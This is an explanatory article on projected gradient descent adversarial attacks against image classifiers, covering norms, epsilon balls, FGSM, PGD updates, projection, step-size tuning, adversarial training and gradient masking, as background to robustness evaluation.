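# Projected gradient descent attacks and the saliency-guided "enhanced PGD" variant

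## What are adversarial perturbations and the epsilon ball?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine learning model's input that an attacker computes to make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. If an attacker adds the right faint pattern to a photograph of a dog, a classifier that had recognised the dog may output "airplane", although a person would still see the same dog. Defence has proved hard, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

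The standard way to compute such a pattern is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only a model's gradients. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) described an enhanced version that uses a saliency map, an array that scores how much each pixel matters to the model's prediction, to keep the change on the pixels that matter most. Both attacks need the gradient of the model's loss and a limit on the size of the change.

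### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. These are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so each image is an array x of 150,528 numbers. The perturbation δ is an array of the same shape, and the attacked image is x + δ.

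From this array the classifier computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. In the notation of Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which documents a software library of attacks and defences, Z_i(x) is the logit of class i and F_i(x) its probability:

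F_i(x) = exp(Z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(Z_j(x))

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for airplane. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the classifier predicts dog. If a perturbation changes the logits to 2.5, 3 and 0, the probabilities become 36.6%, 60.4% and 3.0%, and the classifier predicts cat.

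The usual measure of how wrong the classifier is on an image with the true class y is the cross-entropy loss:

L(x, y) = −log F_y(x)

The dog photograph's loss, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.14 before the perturbation and 1.00 after it. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y), shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel value to raise the loss. It is an array with the same shape as the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value increases. Raising the loss therefore means increasing values with positive entries and decreasing those with negative entries. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients for training, gives all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through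 the network.

### How large is a perturbation?

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace the dog with an airplane. The problem only becomes interesting once the change has to be small, and for that researchers need a measure of size, a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the ℓp norm:

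‖δ‖_p = (Σ_i |δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives two of the four measures in common use. As p grows without limit the formula approaches the largest single change, which is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 "norm" is a plain count of changed pixels. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was.)

An example image has three grey pixels with values 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20. One perturbation brightens the first pixel by 0.03, darkens the second by 0.04 and leaves the third unchanged. Another brightens all three by 0.04.

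| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) | δ = (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed pixels | 2 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two are the same size under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the other three. For colour images, the ℓ0 count also needs a convention. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed. They add that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

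The epsilon ball is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most a chosen limit ε:

{δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε}

Some papers, including *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), centre the ball on the image and describe it as the set of allowed images, which is equivalent. The ball is round under the ℓ2 norm and a box under the ℓ∞ norm, because the ℓ∞ norm lets each value change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. The attacked image must also remain valid, with every value between 0 and 1.

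A very common limit is ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below 0. The first perturbation in the table lies outside this ball because its second pixel moves by 0.04, more than 8/255 (about 0.031). It lies inside the ball of radius 12/255.

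Papers use different limits. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, taken from the RobustBench benchmark. *VoteAlign* (2026) attacks a CLIP classifier, a network that matches images with text, at 3/255. Jalwana and colleagues illustrate their attack at 12/255, and Wang and colleagues allow 16/255. A success rate means little without its limit, and limits in different norms are not directly comparable. For example, changing every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 limit.

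### Kinds of attack and two ways to score them

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker can compute the model's gradients, which in practice requires its architecture and weights. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also includes knowledge of the training data. Few real attackers know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study the case is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, but a perturbation computed on a substitute model sometimes works on the target model too.

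In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to predict any wrong class, and so raises the loss for the true class y. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to predict a chosen wrong class t, and so lowers L(x + δ, t), the loss computed with t as the label.

The usual score for an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, which some papers call the fooling rate. Definitions vary between papers. Wang and colleagues count every attacked image whose predicted class differs from the true one. *SAIPAS* (2025) counts only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. This filter is sensible because without it, a perturbation of zero would score 20% against a classifier with 80% accuracy. For targeted attacks, *STROKE* (2026) requires the model to predict the target class itself, so an attack meant to turn a dog into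 an "airplane" fails if the model predicts "cat".

Success rate measures only whether the model ranks a wrong class first. Fooling confidence is the probability that the model gives to that wrong class. The attack in the example above succeeded with a fooling confidence of 60.4%, and it would have counted the same toward the success rate at 99.9%. With a thousand classes, a wrong class can rank first with far less than half of the probability.

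Misclassification rate and confidence can rank models in opposite orders. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked two classifiers of handwritten digits with the same method and the same ε of 0.25. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deeper type of model, misclassified only 89.4%, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. The distinction matters for enhanced PGD because Jalwana and colleagues report their main result at a fooling confidence of 99.99%, a much stricter requirement than misclassification alone.

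### From the first examples to repeated gradient steps

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the deep networks that made them famous. NIST traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and, in an early form, to 1988. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, disputes the common belief that it began in 2014. Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks in 2013. According to Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), their paper came out earlier that year than the one that caught the attention of deep learning researchers.

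*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". The researchers chose a wrong class and looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make the network predict it. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong class, and searched for the smallest weight on size at which the attack worked. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale, less than two steps out of 255.

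Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations do, even when the noise is far larger. Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero with adversarial perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n input values and the weights have an average magnitude of m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε·m·n, because every contribution has the same sign. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical change is only ε·m·√n for weights of equal magnitude. For an image of 150,528 values,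 the attacker's change is 388 times the typical random change, although neither moves any value by more than ε.

If a neural network behaves roughly linearly close to an image, the gradient of its loss can stand in for the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel image is (0.5, −2.0, 0.1). FGSM with ε = 8/255 brightens the first and third pixels by 8 steps and darkens the second by 8. The third pixel barely affects the loss, but the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel separately, so changing it less would not allow a larger change to the others. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute entries, here 0.031 × 2.6, or about 0.08, the largest possible within the ball.

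The prediction assumes that the gradient at the original image holds for the whole step, but a network's gradient changes along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions, which counts against the linear account of why adversarial examples exist. FGSM still works often enough to be useful, but a single step can fall well short of the strongest attack the limit allows. On ImageNet, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured an error rate of about 63% to 69% for every ε from 2/255 to 32/255, so a limit sixteen times larger barely helped the attacker.

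The remedy is to take many small steps and compute a fresh gradient before each one. The same three authors had introduced this method earlier that year in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). At each step, they changed each pixel value by 1 on the 255-point scale, then clipped the image back to within ε of the original. For ε = 16, they took 20 steps. PGD is essentially this procedure. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the network ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255, FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images and its iterated form, with ten steps, on 99.6%. This advantage depended on white-box access. When they showed the same attacked images to a different network, VGG-16, the iterated attack succeeded on only 36.5% and FGSM on 54.6%.

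*Adversarial examples in the physical world* also introduced the target that enhanced PGD uses. ImageNet has many closely related classes, and an untargeted attack often produces what its authors considered an uninteresting error, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. They therefore aimed at the least likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image:

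y_LL = argmin_y F_y(x)

For a well-trained classifier, the least likely class, y_LL, is usually very different from the true class, so the attack might make the classifier mistake a dog for an airplane. At each step, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of L(x, y_LL) instead of adding the sign of the gradient of the loss for the true class.

Aiming at the class the model ranks least likely can make an attack stronger. When Kurakin and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained Inception v3 network at ε = 16, the untargeted iterated attack left an accuracy of 25.9%, and the one aimed at the least likely class left 0.7%. Those figures count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, whether or not the model chose the target class. Jalwana and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that their attack bring the class the model ranked last to near certainty.

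## How does PGD build a perturbation step by step?

At each step, PGD computes the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image, changes the perturbation slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and projects it back into the epsilon ball if it has moved outside. The formulas for the change and the projection depend on the norm that defines the ball.

### The problem and the algorithm

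The aim is to find the perturbation within the limit that raises the loss most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

The first condition keeps δ in the epsilon ball, and the second keeps the attacked image valid. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states both, but many papers leave the second implicit. Mądry and colleagues came to this problem while trying to train resistant classifiers. They wanted weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation in the ball, so they first had to find that perturbation.

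No formula gives the exact answer for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that it is generally computationally intractable to verify that no perturbation in the ball changes the predicted class. PGD therefore searches for a perturbation. If it finds one that fools the model, the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed search does not prove that the image is safe.

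For the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker chooses a limit ε, a step size α and a number of steps T, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random, uniformly between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient g = ∇ₓL(x + δ, y) at the current attacked image.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ.
4. Project δ onto the epsilon ball by replacing any entry above ε with ε and any entry below −ε with −ε.
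5. Clip x + δ again, so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T steps are complete, and output x + δ.

Papers often write the whole update in one line, with Π for the projection:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y)))

The word "descent" is confusing because the attacker is trying to raise the loss. The term comes from optimisation, where the standard task is to minimise a function, and Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss.

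Apart from the random start, PGD is the iterated attack that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio published a year earlier. Nicolae and colleagues implement that older attack in their software library as PGD with the ℓ∞ norm and no random start. Only the start is random. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, the attacker draws one random point in the ball and then takes 20 deterministic steps. A second run from the same point would produce the same perturbation, so running the attack again can only help if it starts from a different point.

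The targeted version uses the loss for the chosen wrong class t and subtracts the step:

δ ← Π(δ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, t)))

The computer scientist Anish Athalye describes the same attack as maximising the log-probability of the target class inside an ℓ∞ box. This is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of that log-probability.

The untargeted loss depends only on the probability of the true class and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It is 4.6 when the probability is 1% and 13.8 when it is one in a million. The probability taken from the true class can go to one wrong class or spread over several. The targeted loss has a minimum of zero, which the attacker could reach only by giving the target class a probability of 100%. At the fooling confidence of 60.4% in the earlier cat example, the loss for "cat" is 0.50. A targeted attack would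 continue to lower this loss, even though the model already predicts "cat".

### Which change raises the loss fastest?

Suppose the attacker may change the current perturbation by a small step v. To a first approximation, the new loss is the old loss plus the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that pixel value:

L(x + δ + v, y) ≈ L(x + δ, y) + Σ_i g_i v_i

The best step v makes this sum as large as possible while satisfying ‖v‖_p ≤ α, where α is the step size. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) defines the step this way for any norm. The attacker usually measures the step with the same norm as the ball.

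Under the ℓ∞ norm, each entry of v can lie anywhere between −α and α, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise each product g_i v_i separately. If g_i is positive, the best choice is v_i = α, and if g_i is negative, it is v_i = −α. This gives the sign step:

v = α · sign(g)

Each pixel value contributes α|g_i| to the predicted rise in the loss, so the total is α‖g‖₁, the step size times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

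The ℓ2 norm limits the length of the whole step, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the sum Σ_i g_i v_i is at most ‖g‖₂ · ‖v‖₂, and that it reaches this value only if v points in the same direction as g. The best step is the gradient itself, rescaled to length α:

v = α · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is α‖g‖₂.

Under the ℓ1 norm, the attacker has a total amount of change to distribute among the pixel values, and each unit of change to value i raises the loss by |g_i|. The loss therefore rises most when all the change goes to the value whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) described all three steps two years before Mądry and colleagues' paper, and observed that the ℓ1 version changes only one or a few entries. Changing one value at a time is slow, so practical ℓ1 attacks change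 several. Maini and colleagues pick a random number between 5 and 20 at each step and divide the step equally among that many values.

The previous section applied FGSM to a gradient of (0.5, −2.0, 0.1). For the same gradient and a step size of 0.01, the three norms give quite different steps:

| Norm | Step v | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.0100, −0.0100, 0.0100) | 0.026 |
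| ℓ2 | (0.0024, −0.0097, 0.0005) | 0.021 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.0100, 0) | 0.020 |

A limit of 0.01 on each value permits more total change than a limit of 0.01 on the ℓ2 norm, so the larger rise under ℓ∞ does not make it the better norm. Because the third pixel has one twentieth of the second pixel's influence on the loss, the ℓ2 step changes it by one twentieth as much. The ℓ∞ step changes both pixels by the same amount.

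All three steps use the gradient's direction but ignore its overall size, so they move the perturbation just as far when the gradient is small. According to Maini and colleagues, gradients at the original image are typically too small for plain gradient steps to make efficient progress. With cross-entropy loss, for example, the derivative with respect to the true class's logit is F_y − 1. If the model gives the true class a probability of 99.99%, that derivative is only −0.0001, and the gradient for every pixel is correspondingly small.

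The predictions in the table hold only for small steps. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised step are optimal for their norms up to an error that grows with the square of the step size. Halving the step therefore cuts the error per step to about a quarter. Covering the same distance then takes twice as many steps, but the total error still falls by about half. This is the mathematical reason to take many small steps instead of FGSM's single large one.

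### How does projection work?

Repeated steps eventually take the perturbation out of the ball, so projection replaces it with the nearest perturbation inside the ball. Nicolae et al. and Maini et al. both measure "nearest" by Euclidean distance, even when a different norm defines the ball.

For the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box, the nearest point comes from clipping each entry separately:

Π(δ)_i = min(max(δ_i, −ε), ε)

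For example, an image has three pixels with values 0.50, 0.99 and 0.20, and the attack uses a limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. For simplicity, the perturbation starts at zero and all three gradient entries stay positive, so each step brightens every pixel by 2/255, or about 0.008, before any clipping.

| After step | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.200 |
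| 1 | 0.508 | 0.998 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 1.000 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 1.000 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 1.000 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 1.000 | 0.231 |

Without projection, five steps would change the first and third pixels by 10/255, to 0.539 and 0.239. Projection limits the change to 8/255, so these pixels stop at 0.531 and 0.231. The second pixel stops sooner because it reaches white, the maximum value of 1.00. Its second step would take it to 1.006, but clipping returns it to 1.00. Its total change is 0.01, less than a third of what the epsilon ball allows.

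As long as the gradients stay positive, a sixth step would leave the image unchanged. But a pixel at its limit can still move back toward its original value. If the gradient entry for the first pixel turned negative, the next step would darken it by 2/255, and its change from the original would fall to 6/255.

The ℓ2 ball is round, so the nearest point lies on the straight line back to the centre. If the perturbation is too long, projection shortens it without changing its direction:

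Π(δ) = δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

Suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient is (3, 4), with a step size of 1 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the normalised step is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Starting from zero, this step makes the perturbation twice the allowed length, so projection halves it to (0.3, 0.4). If both pixels started at 0.50, the attacked image is (0.80, 0.90), which needs no clipping.

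The attack can continue even though the perturbation is already at its maximum length. If the gradient at the new image is (4, 3), the next step adds (0.8, 0.6), which gives (1.1, 1.0), and projection scales this back to about (0.37, 0.34). The length is still 0.5, so the perturbation has in effect moved along the surface of the ball, toward the first pixel, which now has the larger gradient.

Projection onto the ℓ1 ball reduces the absolute value of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, so that the absolute values add up to ε. With a limit of 0.6, the perturbation (0.50, −0.30, 0.05) is too large because its absolute values add up to 0.85. Reducing each by 0.10 gives (0.40, −0.20, 0), which adds up to 0.6 in absolute value. The third entry becomes zero because it was smaller than 0.10. ℓ1 projection removes small changes in this way, while ℓ∞ and ℓ2 projection do not. Maini and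 colleagues' algorithm finds the amount to subtract by sorting the entries by size.

The final clip to valid pixel values can interfere with the projection before it. This does not happen under the ℓ∞ norm, because both operations act on each value separately. Under the other norms, clipping can leave part of the allowed perturbation unused. For example, if ℓ1 projection assigns a change of +0.4 to a pixel that is already white, clipping cancels that change without making the 0.4 available to other pixels.

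In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) proved that, for the ℓ1 ball, projecting first and clipping afterwards never gives a larger perturbation than an exact projection onto the set of allowed, valid images, and gives a strictly smaller one under fairly weak conditions. The attack then cannot reach part of the allowed set. Exact projection strengthened almost every ℓ1 attack they tested. The problem is most pronounced for ℓ1 because its usual limits are much larger. Croce and Hein use 12 for ℓ1, while the standard limits are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

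### How do step size, number of steps and restarts interact?

Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD can change a pixel value by at most the step size times the number of steps. If that product is smaller than ε, an attack that starts from zero perturbation cannot reach the edge of the ball. With a random start, some values begin near the wrong edge and must move almost 2ε to reach the opposite one.

PGD can fall short of the allowed perturbation size without anyone noticing. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that with some standard step sizes, PGD did not reach the boundary of the ball. The effective limit in those runs was well below the stated ε, which would make any model look more resistant than it was.

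Mądry and colleagues avoided this in one set of tests by taking 100 steps of 2.5 · ε/100. The total distance of 2.5ε is enough to reach the boundary from any starting point, with some left over for movement along it. Other published settings differ widely:

| Source and data | Norm and limit | Step size | Steps | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3ε |
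| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, strongest test | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 0.003 | 40 | 4ε |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 5ε |
| Doldo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2/255 | up to 1,000 | 250ε |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. In the seven-step setting, a value that starts at −8/255 can reach at most +6/255. Researchers accept such short attacks in training because they must attack every image again on each pass through the data, and they use longer attacks for testing. Maini and colleagues used 50 ℓ2 steps in training and 500 in testing.

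With a large step size, PGD moves quickly but cannot settle on a precise value. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel changes by 5/255, and the step size is 2/255. In units of 1/255, the change goes from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, then alternates between 4 and 6 without ever reaching 5. A smaller step size would get closer but take more steps.

Doldo and colleagues found that whole perturbations often get caught in these loops, with some values held at the limit while others alternate. One attack on a CIFAR-10 model began alternating between two perturbations after 845 steps. Because the steps are deterministic, an attack that returns to an earlier perturbation will repeat the same loop forever, so further steps are wasted. Stopping at the first repeat reduced the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models and gave exactly the same measured accuracy as the full 1,000 steps.

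If PGD gets stuck in a loop or at a low peak in the loss, the attacker can restart it from a new random point. The attacker runs PGD several times on the same image and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of runs. Against one of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifiers, going from 40 steps and one run to 100 steps and 20 runs took 50 times as many gradient computations and lowered the accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

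Restarts often help less than that. Doldo and colleagues gave PGD a budget of 500 steps per image on seven defended models, and compared stopping when the attack first began to loop with restarting at that point. Restarting lowered accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point more. An attacker with limited computing time should first make sure the steps can reach the boundary, then add steps until the loss stops rising, and only then use restarts.

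### Why does PGD use its whole budget?

Plain PGD optimizes only the loss. It limits the size of the perturbation but does not favor smaller perturbations within that limit.

Consider two perturbations of a 224 × 224 photograph. One changes 10,000 of the 150,528 values by 2/255 and gives the target class a probability of 99.98%, for a targeted loss of about 0.0002. The other changes every value by 8/255 and gives the target class a probability of 99.99%, for a loss of about 0.0001. The second is better by PGD's objective because its loss is lower, even though it changes about fifteen times as many values, each by four times as much.

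A higher limit ε can never reduce the maximum loss, because the larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one. In a linear model, the best ℓ∞ perturbation changes every value that affects the loss by exactly +ε or −ε. Neural networks are not linear, but PGD produces similar perturbations for them. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 images and found that most of the changes were at the limit, with similar results on ImageNet.

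The sign step builds the perturbation faster because it moves a value by the full step size whether its gradient entry is 2.0 or 0.0001. A value stays unchanged only if its entry is exactly zero, which seems to be rare. When Doldo and colleagues inspected the gradients in runs that had entered a loop, every entry was nonzero. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that taking the sign makes full use of the ℓ∞ budget but makes the step's direction less accurate, because it discards the differences in gradient magnitude between pixels.

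*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) compared the sign step with the raw gradient in seven-step attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with ε = 8/255. The sign step left 86.9% of pixels at the ε limit, compared with 59.1% for the raw gradient, which never changed many of the others. The paper attributes the sign step's greater strength to this wider spread of changes.

But RGD, a variant that the paper proposes, was a stronger attack than PGD even though it pushed fewer pixels to the limit (70.6%). Some of the change that plain PGD makes is therefore unnecessary, even for raising the loss.

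In the three-pixel gradient of (0.5, −2.0, 0.1), such waste could lie in the third pixel, which accounts for a third of the sign step's total change but less than 4% of the predicted rise in the loss. In a real photograph, a large area of plain sky may consist mostly of pixels with similarly small gradients.

The random start also adds noise. A value drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has an average magnitude of ε/2, so at ε = 8/255 the attack changes pixel values by an average of 4 levels on the 0–255 scale before it computes its first gradient. The later steps adjust the perturbation according to its effect on the loss, and they have no mechanism for shrinking the noise on unimportant pixels.

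Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack also tends to use the full limit, because its steps push the perturbation outward until it reaches the surface of the ball. But the noise is less even because pixels with larger gradients receive larger changes. The claim that PGD covers nearly the whole image with noise of similar strength applies to the ℓ∞ version, which is the most widely used.

Doldo and colleagues report that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, always completes the chosen number of steps without checking whether the model is already wrong. The attack often succeeds very early. Against an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, with steps of 1/255, the median number of steps needed to fool the model was three. Three steps from a zero perturbation change each pixel value by at most 3/255, so for at least half of the images,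 the attack succeeded before any value reached the 4/255 limit.

In a targeted attack, the steps stay the same size as the attack succeeds. The gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − F_t, where F_t is the probability the model assigns to the target class, but each step uses only the gradient's sign, so a step taken at 99.99% fooling confidence is as large as the first.

Other attacks, including those by Szegedy and colleagues and later by Carlini and Wagner, penalize the size of the perturbation in the objective. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Gazo and colleagues, 2019) compares this approach with PGD for the ℓ2 norm. With the same settings for all images, PGD is generally faster, but its perturbations are larger. The paper's version of PGD takes smaller steps as the probability of the target class approaches 50%, and stops as soon as the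 image fools every model under attack. This version won the targeted track of a 2019 competition that rewarded small perturbations.

An attacker can make plain PGD's perturbation less visible by lowering ε or stopping early, but both reduce the change regardless of where it falls in the image. Enhanced PGD keeps the ε-ball and adds a term to the objective that penalises changes outside the pixels the model relies on.

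## How reliably does PGD find the worst perturbation in the ball?

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues argued that it still does about as well as any gradient-based attack could. Later tests supported this claim for some models and badly contradicted it for others. Stronger attacks have since replaced plain PGD as the standard test of a defence.

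### The evidence for a "universal" attack

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from 100,000 random points per image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell within a narrow range, without outliers. The perturbations that produced them were about as far apart as random points in the ball and nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of these perturbations but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seemed to contain many separate peaks of almost equal loss, so it hardly mattered which one PGD reached.

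They conjectured that no other first-order attack (one that uses only the loss and its gradient) would find much higher peaks. PGD would then be "universal" in the sense that a model that resisted it would resist every first-order attack. They also conceded that restarts cannot rule out an isolated, much higher peak. If only a millionth of the ball led to such a peak, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time.

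They needed a reliable attack for adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images so that it will resist them. They wrote the task as a min-max problem, with θ for the network's weights:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

At each training step, PGD searches for the inner maximum by perturbing a batch of images, and the training algorithm then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Under Danskin's theorem, the weight gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds here, but the training loss still fell steadily. Training does fail when the inner attack is weak. Networks trained with FGSM at larger values of ε learned to handle FGSM's narrow set of perturbations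 but had no resistance to PGD.

Their main CIFAR-10 model, trained with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. An ordinarily trained network's robust accuracy at this ε is about zero.

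### Three ways for PGD to fail

A badly chosen step size can keep PGD from reaching the edge of the ball or trap it in a loop. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that taking more steps does not solve the problem. They attacked four adversarially trained models for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, using a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Whichever step size they used, the loss tended to level off below the best value they could reach by other means, so a large number of steps is poor evidence that an attack was strong.

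The cross-entropy loss can also leave PGD without a direction. Its gradient is

∇ₓL(x, y) = (F_y − 1) ∇ₓZ_y + Σ_{i≠y} F_i ∇ₓZ_i

where F_i is the probability of class i and Z_i its logit. Every term is tiny if the model is nearly certain of the true class. The sign step can cope with that, but not with a gradient that the computer rounds to exactly zero.

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 doesn't change its predictions, but it can stop PGD from working. For the dog photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probability of "cat" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD stays where it started. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, where the gradient was zero at almost every pixel. PGD began to work when Croce and Hein divided the model's logits by a constant.

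Large logits are one cause of gradient masking, in which a model lacks useful gradients although small perturbations can still fool it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences whose design produces this effect and distinguished three causes.

Some defences contain an operation without a usable derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation gives the attacker no useful gradient. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's output and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Rounding barely changes the image, so the approximation here can leave the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation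 (BPDA).

Other defences change the image or the network at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Others pass the image through a long loop of computation, in which gradients shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the image as a function of another variable and optimising that variable instead.

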